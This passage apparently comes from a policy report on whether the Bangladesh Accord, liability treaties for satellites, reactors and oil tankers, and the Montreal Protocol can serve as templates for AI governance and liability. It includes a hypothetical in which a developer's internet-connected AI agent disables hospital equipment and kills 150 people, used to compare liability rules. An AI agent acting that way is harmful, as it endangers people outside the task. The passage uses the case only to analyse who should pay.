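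The tribunal kept the brands' names secret. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2017) explains that the tribunal was balancing the public's interest in the Accord against the brands' reputations, which the agreement protected by keeping links between brands and factories confidential. The secrecy spared the two companies much of the bad publicity a safety case would normally bring, though it may also have helped them settle.

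In November 2017 the tribunal ordered the parties to hand over documents by the 21st. Two days after that deadline, the unions and the first brand suspended their case for talks, and they settled in December. The second brand settled in January 2018, two months before the planned hearing. It agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or roughly $13,000 each on average, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). Another $300,000 went to a union fund. The tribunal formally closed the first case on 17 July, after the brand had met its obligations, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018).

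Both cases settled, so no arbitrator decided how much a brand had to pay to make repairs "financially feasible". The cases still affected other companies. *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* (The Fashion Law, 2021) reports that lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills advised brands considering the next agreement to note the "potentially far-reaching impact" of its commitments.

### Four agreements in a row

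The unions and brands have replaced the agreement three times.

| Agreement | Term | Brands that signed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 Accord | May 2013 to May 2018 | 40 at first; 220 by July 2015 |
| 2018 Transition Accord | June 2018 to May 2021 | Over 190 |
| 2021 International Accord | September 2021 to October 2023 | 77 at first; 199 by October 2023 |
| 2023 International Accord | November 2023 to December 2026, then to December 2029 unless a party gives notice | 300 by September 2026 |

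The parties agreed on the first renewal in June 2017, almost a year before the original Accord expired. The new text was meant to lead to a handover to a national regulator. A committee of brands, unions, factory owners, the ILO and the Bangladeshi government could approve an early handover only unanimously (UNI Global Union, *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases—resulting in millions-of-dollars in settlements—officially closed*, 2018), so the unions had a veto.

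Bangladesh's courts made that veto much less useful. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord on Fire & Building safety to cease operations in country* (2018) reports that the High Court issued a restraining order against the new agreement in April 2018, and that the programme faced closure by 30 November. The government said its own inspection body could take over, which the Accord disputed. An appeal court allowed several extensions for negotiations, then made clear there would be no more. Days before the decisive hearing in May 2019, the Accord agreed with the factory owners' association to hand over its work. The court accepted the deal, which gave the programme another 281 working days.

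On 1 June 2020 a new Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC; RMG stands for ready-made garments), took over the Accord's local staff, offices and inspections. Its board has 18 members, six each from factory owners, brands and unions, according to Just Style. The unions' share fell from half of the party seats on the Accord's committee to a third of the seats on the RSC's board. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Memo on the RMG Sustainability Council* quotes a Bangladeshi think tank's finding that this shift made it harder to make decisions and to stay independent and transparent.

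The council took over the inspections but not the unions' power to pursue brands in their home countries, according to The Business Standard's *Retailers and unions extend legally binding worker safety accord in Bangladesh*. That power depended on the contract between brands and unions, which was due to expire in May 2021. With no replacement signed, IndustriALL and UNI gave notice that they would leave the council on 1 June, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Accord unions to withdraw from RMG council*. Their threat to leave put pressure on the brands, because a council without unions would have looked much like the industry policing itself. In August the two sides agreed on the International Accord, which kept binding arbitration and allowed expansion to other countries.

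Each of these renewals required the unions to collect signatures again, and the 2021 agreement started with far fewer brands than the one before. The 2023 agreement avoids this by renewing itself for three years unless "either party" gives at least 90 days' notice. For the term ending on 31 December 2026, the deadline for notice was 2 October. In September the International Accord still described the renewal as automatic, and the agreement should run until the end of 2029 if nobody gave notice in time. "Either party" is unclear in an agreement between two union federations and 300 brands, because the text does not specify whether one brand's notice would end the agreement for everyone or only for that brand.

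The International Accord (2023) also fills the gaps in the original arbitration clause. Dutch law governs the agreement, the seat of arbitration is The Hague, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration administers cases before a single arbitrator. A brand can leave by stopping all purchases from a country with a safety programme, but it must follow the rules for as long as it buys there.

The agreement now covers more than 2,000 factories with over 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. Its expansion has met resistance. According to The Financial Express' *BGMEA, RSC at odds over expansion* (2025), the Bangladeshi factory owners' association told its members in November 2025 not to answer the council's requests about complaints unrelated to safety. By February 2026 the wider complaints system was on hold. IndustriALL reported that more than 100 brands had signed up again in Pakistan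 early in 2026, but that four, including Hugo Boss, said they would not.

### The rival scheme without unions

Gap, Walmart and other mainly North American companies stayed out of the Accord and in July 2013 set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, also for five years. The Alliance inspected factories, published reports and cut off suppliers that failed to make repairs. But unions did not sign its agreement and had no legal way, such as arbitration, to make a company meet its obligations. The Alliance ended in 2018, while the Accord's members negotiated a successor.

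The Alliance nevertheless reported when it ended that its factories had completed about nine-tenths of their repairs, a share at least as high as the Accord's. This weakens the claim that arbitration explains the Accord's results. In both schemes, a factory that refused repairs lost customers, and both began under intense public pressure after Rana Plaza. Many factories also supplied members of both, so the Accord's stricter rules may have improved the Alliance's figures. Arbitration more clearly affects brands that do not do their part, as the two settlements showed. The unions' role helps to explain why the Accord outlasted its first term.

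### How far the parallel with AI goes

| Clause | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|
| Limits | Brands may not keep buying from factories that refuse repairs |
| Verification | Independent inspectors, public reports and a complaints system for workers |
| Sanctions | Factories lose orders; unions can take brands to arbitration |
| Liability | Brands help to make repairs affordable; no fund for injured workers |
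| Rollback | Factories correct hazards by set deadlines |
| Duration | Fixed terms; automatic renewal since 2023 |

A brand lost little by dropping a factory. If it had 40 similar suppliers, it had to move only a fortieth of its orders, while the factory could lose most of its business. An AI company that agrees to hold back a dangerous model gives up more, because the model is its own product and perhaps its most valuable one.

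The brands' position is closer to that of the companies that buy from AI developers or supply them with computing power. Banks and hospitals, for example, could promise to use models only from developers that admit independent inspectors. That promise could be hard to keep because there are only a few frontier developers, and some customers and suppliers depend heavily on one of them. Cutting off OpenAI would be very expensive for Microsoft, for instance. A joint refusal to deal with a developer could also raise antitrust problems, as a joint pause could.

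The unions' role is the part of the Accord that an AI agreement could copy most directly. Brands had little reason to sue each other, since proving a rival's breach would have meant paying legal costs for almost no gain. The unions represented the people in danger and could sue because they had signed the contract. AI companies could likewise sign with an organisation of their employees, a consumer group or an insurer. Many legal systems also allow a contract to give enforceable rights to someone who has not signed it.

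An outside organisation with a contractual right to sue an AI company would need evidence and money to do so. The unions had inspection reports, and a large law firm represented them without charge. The outside organisation could base its claim on what embedded evaluators, such as those at Anthropic, publish.

Arbitrators would also need promises specific enough to rule on. An engineer can calculate how much weight a column will bear, and anyone can check whether a factory reinforced it by the deadline. No comparable test exists for whether a frontier model is safe, so a promise to admit inspectors by a certain date, or to wait 14 days before using a new model for research, would be much easier to enforce than a promise of "robust" controls.

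Even a clear promise would need faster arbitration than the Accord provided. The unions waited 17 months from their first filing to their first settlement. In that time, the secret AI programme in Gan's example would have caught up. An arbitrator would need the power to order a stop within days.

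## Liability treaties for satellites, nuclear accidents and oil spills

The Bangladesh Accord required brands to help pay for safer factories but set up no fund for injured workers. States have agreed in advance who compensates the victims of accidents involving satellites, nuclear reactors and oil tankers. These accidents can harm people in another country, who might otherwise have to sue a foreign company in a foreign court and prove that it was careless.

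The table compares the main rules now in force. Some amounts are in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit worth roughly $1.40 that the International Monetary Fund calculates from five major currencies.

| | Satellites | Nuclear reactors | Oil tankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The launching state | The reactor's operator, then states | The ship's owner, then oil importers |
| Fault or strict liability | Strict for damage on the ground or to aircraft; fault for damage in space | Strict | Strict |
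| Cap | None | Each state sets it; at least €700 million (revised Paris Convention) or SDR 300 million (revised Vienna Convention) | SDR 4.5 million to about SDR 90 million, depending on the ship's size |
| Insurance | Not required | Compulsory | Compulsory for ships carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil |
| Back-up fund | None | Public money, up to €1.5 billion in total in much of western Europe; a separate worldwide fund | Up to SDR 203 million in total, or SDR 750 million for states that joined a further fund |

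These treaties cover compensation after an accident and leave prevention mostly to other rules. None of them limits how many satellites a country may launch or how many reactors it may build.

### A nuclear satellite over Canada

Under the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), the launching state pays for damage a satellite causes, even if a private company owns the satellite. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the satellite, procures the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. When several states qualify, the victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them, and the launching states then divide the cost among themselves.

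The convention does not cap liability. The launching state has to restore victims to the condition they would have been in without the accident. Only the victims' government can bring a claim under the convention, and it has to do so through diplomatic channels, normally within a year. If a further year of negotiation fails, either government can demand a three-member claims commission, but the commission's decision is only a recommendation unless both sides have agreed to be bound.

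The one major claim under the convention followed the crash of Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor. It broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris, some of it potentially lethal, across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet Union had not warned Canada before the satellite came down, and its ambassador said afterwards that any pollution could only be local and insignificant.

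The search and clean-up lasted until October and cost about C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, according to the *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). That was about half of the claim and a fifth of the cost. *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, explains that Canada claimed only its extra costs, leaving out staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway. Canada also asked for no interest. The settlement did not expressly acknowledge Soviet liability.

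Canada had a strong case. Under strict liability it did not have to prove fault, Soviet officials had admitted that the satellite was theirs, and one fragment had Cyrillic lettering. The main legal doubt was whether debris that injured nobody counted as damage. Canada argued that contaminated land was damaged property, but no commission ever ruled on this. Nobody could compel the Soviet government to pay, so Canada still had to negotiate. The two sides held three rounds of talks in 1980 and settled more than three years after the crash.

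Proving fault can be even harder. The convention requires proof of fault for damage in orbit, where a dead Russian satellite and a working American one, Iridium 33, collided in 2009. LiveLaw's *Liability Without Accountability* notes that no state pursued a claim. Each side could have blamed the other, since Russia had left a dead satellite in a busy orbit and the American operator had not moved its own out of the way.

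### How the nuclear conventions divide the bill

Western European states drew up the Paris Convention on nuclear liability in 1960. The Vienna Convention of 1963, open to states worldwide, followed under the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both rely on the same rules:

- Strict liability: the operator pays for nuclear damage without proof of fault, with narrow exceptions such as war.
- Channelling: victims can claim only from the operator. If a faulty valve causes an accident, the company that made the valve owes them nothing.
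- Caps: each state may limit the operator's liability, but not below a minimum amount.
- Compulsory insurance: the operator has to hold insurance or other financial security for its liability.
- A single court system: courts in one state, usually the one where the accident happened, hear the claims, and the other parties enforce their judgments.

Channelling spares victims from finding out which of hundreds of suppliers caused the accident. It also lets insurers put their money into one large policy for the operator instead of covering every supplier against the same accident. Suppliers benefit too, because liability for a faulty valve cannot bankrupt them. India's 2010 nuclear liability law let operators recover money from suppliers of faulty equipment, and foreign reactor builders largely stayed away. India dropped that rule in December 2025.

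The Vienna Convention originally let states limit an operator's liability to as little as $5 million. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 contaminated farmland across Europe, but the Soviet Union belonged to neither the Vienna nor the Paris Convention and paid nothing to victims abroad. States responded by linking the two conventions in 1988 and then slowly raising the liability amounts. A 2004 revision of the Paris Convention took effect only in January 2022.

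Most members of the revised Paris Convention also belong to the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which adds public money. Suppose an accident at a reactor in one of these countries causes €1.4 billion of damage, and national law sets the operator's liability at the minimum:

| Tier | Who pays | Maximum | Share of €1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator and its insurers | €700 million | €700 million |
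| 2 | The state where the reactor stands | €500 million | €500 million |
| 3 | All members of the Brussels convention together | €300 million | €200 million |

The members divide the third tier by a formula weighted 65% by the thermal power of their reactors and 35% by the size of their economies. If the damage came to €3 billion, the three tiers would cover only half of it. Some countries therefore go beyond the minimum. Germany, for instance, does not cap its operators' liability.

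The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, in force since 2015, is meant to connect countries that belong to different nuclear treaties or to none. Its members include the United States, Japan, India and Canada. The country where the accident happens must make the first SDR 300 million available, through its operator or from public money. All the members then pay into a shared fund. Most of each country's contribution is SDR 300 per megawatt of its reactors' thermal capacity, so a large 3,000-megawatt reactor adds SDR 900,000. With the present members, the fund would probably total somewhat more than SDR 100 million.

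Half of that fund is normally reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened. Suppose damage reaches SDR 500 million and the fund contains SDR 120 million. The first tier pays SDR 300 million and the fund pays SDR 120 million, of which SDR 60 million goes only to foreign victims. The treaty provides no money for the remaining SDR 80 million.

A severe accident could cost far more than any of these tiers cover. The operator of Japan's Fukushima plant has paid victims of the 2011 accident more than ¥10 trillion, very roughly €60 billion, or about 40 times the Brussels total. Japanese law did not cap the operator's liability, but the operator could not have paid this alone, so the government lent it the money. China, which has more than 50 reactors, has not joined any of these conventions.

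The United States raises more money than the treaties require by making reactor owners insure one another. Each site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners together pay up to roughly $160 million for every reactor in the country, which brings the total to about $16 billion.

### Tanker owners write their own rules

In March 1967 the supertanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off south-west England and spilled 119,000 tonnes of crude oil. At the time, recovering costs after a spill broadly depended on proving that the shipowner had been negligent, according to *Our History* by ITOPF, the tanker owners' federation set up after the accident. *International Oil Pollution* (1983), a study by the US General Accounting Office, reports that Britain and France spent more than $16 million on the clean-up and settled with the ship's owners for $7.2 million.

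Seven oil companies, including BP, Shell and Esso, then drafted a voluntary agreement for tanker owners, known as TOVALOP. An industry official quoted by GAO said the companies wanted to deter governments from legislating unilaterally or at least "persuade them by example to legislate sensibly".

Under TOVALOP, a tanker owner either cleaned up a spill itself or reimbursed governments for reasonable clean-up costs, whether or not it was at fault. The agreement took effect in October 1969, when it covered half of the world's tanker tonnage. According to ITOPF's *Celebrating 50 years* (2018), coverage reached 80% six months later. Later versions of the agreement applied to other pollution damage as well as clean-up costs. By 1983 it capped the owner's liability at $160 per gross ton of the ship or $16.8 million, whichever was lower, and required the owner to carry enough insurance to pay the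 maximum.

Cargo owners added a second layer in 1971. Oil companies that joined this contract, known as CRISTAL, paid into a fund in proportion to the oil they received, and the fund covered damage above the tanker owner's share. The *Contract Regarding A Supplement To Tanker Liability For Oil Pollution* sets out the terms for 1994 to 1997. For a tanker of 50,000 tons, the owner had to pay the first SDR 21.9 million:

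3 million + 45,000 × 420 = SDR 21.9 million.

The most that victims could receive from both layers was

32 million + 45,000 × 652 = SDR 61.3 million.

If claims totalled SDR 50 million, the owner paid SDR 21.9 million and the fund paid SDR 28.1 million. If they totalled SDR 80 million, the owner and the fund together paid all but SDR 18.7 million, and the fund divided its money among the claimants in proportion to their claims.

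CRISTAL also gave tanker owners a reason to stay in TOVALOP. Its fund paid only when the ship belonged to a TOVALOP member, so an oil company lost its cover if it hired a non-member's tanker. Some ports also required a certificate that ITOPF issued to members. By 1983, TOVALOP included about 98% of tankers outside the Soviet bloc.

Victims had little power under either agreement. They could not enforce TOVALOP against an owner in court, and CRISTAL was the "sole judge" of claims on its fund. CRISTAL also paid little, settling nine claims for a total of $4.7 million and rejecting three in its first seven years. Claims after the Amoco Cadiz spill off Brittany in 1978 came to about $2 billion. French claimants avoided the liability limits by suing the tanker's American parent company in Chicago, and an appeal court awarded them roughly $200 million in 1992.

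### Why the private agreements ended

The oil industry had always intended TOVALOP and CRISTAL to last only until treaties replaced them. States adopted a convention on shipowners' liability in 1969 and another creating an international compensation fund in 1971, but these took effect only in 1975 and 1978. Many countries took much longer to join. The United States never ratified either, partly because the Senate thought the compensation limits were too low.

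The private agreements therefore lasted much longer than planned. Their members raised the limits in 1987 and kept renewing CRISTAL. Its last version ran for three years and let companies leave on six months' notice, but those that left still had to pay their share for earlier spills. An AI agreement could copy this rule so that a developer could not escape a claim by withdrawing after an accident.

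Improved versions of both treaties came into force in 1996. That November, ITOPF's members voted to end TOVALOP on 20 February 1997, and CRISTAL was allowed to expire the same day, according to *TOVALOP/ITOPF/CRISTAL* (1996), a circular from the Norwegian ship insurer Gard.

*Hole appears in tanker spill cover* (Knott, 1997) reported that only 97 of the 155 member countries of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, had joined the liability convention. An insurer warned that after a spill in a country that had not joined, the owner might walk away, leaving the government to sue a company whose only asset was a wreck. Some in the industry hoped this risk would push the remaining countries to join.

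Private agreements still fill gaps in the oil treaties. Gard explains that owners of small tankers have agreed to reimburse the international fund, which raises their effective liability limit from as little as SDR 4.5 million to SDR 20 million. The agreement allows for changes after ten years, and then every five years, if either shipowners or oil importers have paid more than 55% of the total cost of claims.

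Medium and large oil spills from tankers fell from an average of about 79 a year in the 1970s to fewer than seven in the 2010s, according to ITOPF. Liability may have helped, but ITOPF credits the improvement by the 1980s to safety and pollution-prevention efforts by governments and industry. GAO reports that the US Coast Guard attributed part of an early decline to rules on crew training and equipment.

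### Two agreements that never took effect

Other liability agreements have failed to attract enough countries to enter into force. In 1999, members of the Basel Convention, which regulates trade in hazardous waste, adopted a protocol on compensation for accidents during shipment and disposal. It makes the exporter strictly liable at first and the disposal company liable once it takes over the waste. The protocol needs 20 ratifications and had only about a dozen by 2025, almost all from developing countries. Rich countries that export waste had less reason to join, since the victims would often live elsewhere.

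The other agreement covers environmental emergencies in Antarctica, such as fuel spills. In 2005, the countries that jointly manage the continent adopted an annex requiring whoever causes an emergency to clean it up promptly or pay the cost. The annex takes effect only when all 28 countries that had decision-making rights at the time have approved it. About 20 had done so by 2025, so any of the others can delay it.

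The 1969 oil convention needed only eight ratifications to take effect, including five from countries with large tanker fleets. An AI liability treaty could use a similar rule and take effect once the few countries with frontier developers had joined. It would need those countries under any rule, because without the United States and China it would leave out most of the companies likely to cause a cross-border accident.

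### Who pays for harm from AI today

No international agreement assigns liability for harm from AI. The Council of Europe convention leaves compensation to national law, and the companies' pledges to governments do not cover it. The general law of state responsibility would rarely help victims, because a state normally has to pay only if it has itself broken an obligation. If an American company's AI agent disabled hospitals in Brazil, the United States would not be responsible merely because the company was American.

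The hospitals could sue the company in Brazil and then try to enforce the judgment in the United States. They could also sue in an American court, which might rule that Brazil was the better place to hear the case. Either way, they would probably have to prove that the company was careless or that its product was defective.

In 2022 the European Commission tried to make such claims easier by proposing an AI liability directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. But victims would generally still have had to show that somebody was at fault. Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Liability Directive* argued that this would leave many unable to bring a case about a general-purpose system, because the developer knows so much more about it than they do. The group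 wanted strict liability instead. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement among the EU's lawmakers.

The SAFE AI Act is a draft bill from two Democrats and one Republican in the US House of Representatives. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) mentions mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Civil penalties normally go to the government, not to victims. But according to Transformer's December 2026 comparison of the bills, the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Its sponsors would let states adopt stronger rules. Congress has not passed the bill.

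Representative Lori Trahan has proposed another federal bill, the CLAIM Act, which would remove some obstacles to third-party lawsuits against AI companies (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Proposals for state law go in opposite directions. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also void contracts that shift the developer's costs to someone else, and would allow class actions.

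The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would instead protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

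Suppose a developer carelessly leaves an AI agent with access to the internet, and the agent disables hospital equipment, killing 150 people. Under the Illinois bill, the developer would pay nothing if it had published the documents and had not been reckless. Under Amodei's fault-based proposal, it would have to pay. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, it would have to pay even if it had been careful, provided the deaths counted as catastrophic harm.

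### Would nuclear rules work for AI?

Some researchers want frontier AI to have the same liability rules as nuclear power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers bear strict, exclusive and capped liability for catastrophic AI accidents, backed by compulsory insurance. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers and press them to be safer, as nuclear insurers do with reactor operators.

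Deciding who should be liable is harder for AI. A nuclear operator controls its reactor, but an AI developer may have little control over what happens to its model. If a bank downloads a model, retrains it and connects it to customers' accounts, the bank might be better placed than the developer to prevent an accident. Channelling all liability to the developer would make it clearer to victims whom to sue, but could make the bank less careful. A treaty might channel liability to the developer while the model runs on the developer's servers, and otherwise to whoever operates it. That would encourage developers to avoid liability by releasing their models for download, unless they remained liable for dangers that existed at release.

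Victims would also have to prove which AI system harmed them. Investigators can match spilled oil to a ship, and Canada had pieces of the satellite. An AI agent can act through hacked computers in several countries, and the best evidence may be in the developer's own logs. Strict liability does not help a victim who cannot identify the developer. The international oil fund can pay even if nobody knows which ship caused a spill, and a fund paid for by AI developers could likewise compensate victims who cannot identify the system that harmed them. An AI fund would still need evidence that an AI system was involved, and careful developers would pay for harm caused by careless ones.

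Insurers may not want to cover the risk. GAO found that they were reluctant to insure shipowners with strict and unlimited liability, which is why most oil pollution rules cap what the owner pays. AI is also difficult to insure because one flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of customers on the same day, and insurers have little record of past AI accidents from which to calculate a premium. A cap would limit insurers' losses, and governments or a shared fund could cover part of the rest. A pool like the American nuclear one would be less stable for AI because only a handful of developers could contribute, compared with the owners of more than 90 reactors.

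The main objection to a cap is that it can make a company less careful. Suppose an accident would cost €10 billion, and a developer could cut the yearly chance of it from 1% to 0.5% by spending €20 million a year on safety. The precaution saves society €50 million a year on average, so it is worth the money. How much it saves the developer depends on what the developer would have to pay:

| What the developer pays after an accident | Its average yearly saving from the precaution |
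|---|---|
| The full €10 billion | €50 million |
| €3 billion, after which it is bankrupt | €15 million |
| €700 million, because of a cap | €3.5 million |

A developer has a financial reason to take the precaution only if it would have to pay for the full damage. If its liability were capped, the precaution would cost far more than it saved. But removing the cap does not solve the problem if the developer would go bankrupt before paying the full amount.

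Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive if the policy covers most of the damage and the premium falls when the developer takes precautions. Insurers would have to judge how safe a model is, which may be harder than inspecting a tanker. Another option is to remove the cap in cases of serious misconduct, as the current oil convention does when the owner caused the damage intentionally or recklessly.

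Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, addresses harms that no company could pay for and no insurer would cover. He proposes that courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. In the hospital case, the developer would pay for the 150 deaths and for the risk that the agent could have killed many more. This would give developers a reason to prevent disasters after which nobody could collect compensation. The proposal would work only if such accidents happened before a catastrophe and courts could estimate how close they came to causing one.

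A treaty could instead follow the space convention and make states pay for harm that their AI companies cause abroad. Governments have more money than most companies, and the risk of a large bill would give them a reason to regulate developers strictly. But Canada's experience suggests that victims would depend on diplomacy and might recover only part of their losses. A government could also be reluctant to admit that a secret or military system had caused the harm.

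Before any treaty exists, AI developers could agree, like the seven oil companies, to compensate victims without proof of fault, up to a limit that insurers would accept. Large customers could pay into a fund for damage above that limit and refuse to buy from developers that did not take part, though a boycott might raise antitrust problems. Unlike TOVALOP, the agreement should let victims sue to enforce it. Otherwise, a developer could refuse to pay, and victims would have to bring claims under ordinary national law.

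## The Montreal Protocol

The liability treaties for satellites, reactors and tankers deal mainly with harm that has already happened, while the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) tries to prevent harm by limiting chemicals that destroy ozone. Ozone is a gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam.

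Every UN member state has ratified the Montreal Protocol (Ozone Secretariat, *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 2018). The parties have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the protocol lists.

### Research first, limits later

Governments began with a treaty that did not limit any chemicals. The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), which is unrelated to the Vienna conventions on treaties and nuclear liability, required its parties to cooperate on research, monitor the ozone layer and share data. They also had to work towards common controls if they found that an activity was damaging the ozone layer. Article 8 let them adopt protocols at later meetings, which are separate agreements with specific limits.

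Two months after governments adopted the convention, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Diplomats already had a forum to respond in, and they completed the protocol in September 1987. Its first limit, a freeze on CFCs, began in July 1989, more than four years after the convention. Finke proposes the same two steps for AI, a convention and then a protocol, but would impose limits from the first step because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

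### What the protocol counts

The protocol caps each country's production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFCs, imports 30 and exports 50 therefore consumes 80. A government can calculate this from factory and port records without tracking every spray can.

The protocol caps the total for each group of chemicals, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it can destroy. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1 and a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8, so a country that gives up 8 tonnes of CFC-11 can use 10 more tonnes of CFC-113. This lets industry start with whichever chemical is easiest to replace. A cap on computing power could weight AI chips by speed in the same way.

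The *Montreal Protocol* as first agreed would only have halved CFC use in industrialised countries. The parties later tightened the schedule to this:

| Limit on the main CFCs | Industrialised countries (compared with 1986) | Developing countries (compared with the 1995–97 average) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| Cuts | 75% from 1994 | 50% from 2005, 85% from 2007 |
| Zero | 1996 | 2010 |

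Even after the date when CFC production must reach zero, the parties can allow production for uses they agree are essential, such as asthma inhalers. They decide on each request at their meetings. Recycled CFCs and CFCs that a factory turns entirely into other chemicals do not count toward production.

Every country reports its figures within nine months of the end of the year. The protocol provides for no routine inspections, but one country's reported exports should match another's reported imports.

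### Why nearly every country joined

Countries that stayed outside the protocol lost trade. Its parties could not buy CFCs from non-members from 1990, or sell CFCs to them from 1993. The parties also drew up a list of products containing CFCs, including refrigerators and car air conditioners, that they would no longer import from non-members. A non-member that exported such refrigerators lost another market each time one of its customers joined. The protocol could take effect only once countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so non-members faced a large bloc from the start.

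The ban allowed an exception for countries outside the treaty that obeyed its limits and reported their data. It did not cover goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. The parties considered banning these goods too, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, according to Werksman (1996) in *Compliance and Transition*.

Developing countries used few CFCs and wanted affordable refrigerators, so they had reason to resent a ban. The protocol gave those using less than 0.3 kilograms per person annually ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties added a Multilateral Fund, financed by industrialised countries, to pay the agreed extra cost of switching. If a factory needed $1 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs but would have spent $300,000 on replacements anyway, the fund would cover the other $700,000.

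The fund began with $240 million, Werksman reports, and by 2014 it had provided more than $3 billion, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. If a developing country cannot comply because the money has not arrived, it can report this, and the parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it before their next meeting. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed on the fund. Both also faced the trade ban, so whether the fund or the ban mattered more to them is hard to tell.

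### Tightening the limits without new ratifications

The parties can tighten the limit on a listed chemical by an "adjustment", which binds every party six months after formal notice, without ratification. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, an adjustment needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. For example, if 100 developing countries and 45 others voted, an adjustment supported by all the developing countries but only 20 of the others would fail despite having 120 of the 145 votes.

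The parties appear never to have needed such a vote, though the possibility of one gives a lone objector less power. They agreed on the first *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* in June 1990, and these took effect in March 1991. An adjustment can be tiny. The 1995 *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* tightened the cap on HCFCs, a milder substitute for CFCs, partly by replacing the words "three point one" with "two point eight". By contrast, amending the Council of Europe's AI convention requires unanimity.

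A country that dislikes an adjustment can leave the protocol, but only on a year's notice, so the new limit would normally bind it for a while. Finke notes that no party has ever left.

Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 the parties added HFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they warm the climate. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a, a common HFC, warms it as much as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

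Compliance with the HFC limits is less complete so far. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found that 14 of 122 countries had reported consumption above their baselines (EIA, 2025). Some of these may not be breaches, because some of the data were for 2023, before the first limits for developing countries began in 2024.

### Russia misses its deadline

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998), a case can begin with a complaint from another party, an inquiry by the secretariat or an admission by the country itself. A committee of ten parties looks for an amicable solution and makes recommendations to the meeting of all parties. The Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* consists of assistance, a caution, and suspension of rights under the protocol, such as the right to trade.

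Russia inherited most of the Soviet Union's CFC factories. A 1992 adjustment brought the CFC phase-out forward to 1 January 1996, and it bound Russia even though Russia had not ratified the amendments adopted at the same meeting. In May 1995 Russia gave notice that it would miss the date. It wanted up to five more years, financial help and no new trade restrictions. It also argued that the Soviet collapse was a fundamental change of circumstances, which is a ground for leaving a treaty under international law. Nobody ruled on this argument. Werksman concludes that Russia was seeking sympathy rather than a way out of the treaty.

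In December 1995 the parties combined aid with trade limits. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* allowed Russia to export the chemicals to industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, if Russia made sure that those countries did not resell them. The decision also recommended international aid, but payments would depend on Russia answering the committee's questions.

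The decision left unclear whether Russia could sell to anyone else. Russia stopped exporting to other industrialised countries in July 1996 but continued to supply developing ones, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/31*.

Russia objected to the 1995 decision and demanded a vote. The meeting adopted the decision anyway, on the principle that a single objection does not prevent consensus. If the parties had required unanimity, Russia could have vetoed the measures against it.

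Russia used too many CFCs to qualify for the Multilateral Fund. The Global Environment Facility, another international fund, set aside $60 million in three conditional instalments. The money first went to factories that used CFCs, but the factories had little reason to switch while Russian producers sold CFCs cheaply, according to the World Bank's *Russia Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phaseout Project* (2004).

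Ten governments and the facility therefore offered $26.2 million to close the producers as well (edie, *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*). Seven companies received $17.3 million of it, but only after the World Bank had confirmation that their plants had closed (edie, *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*).

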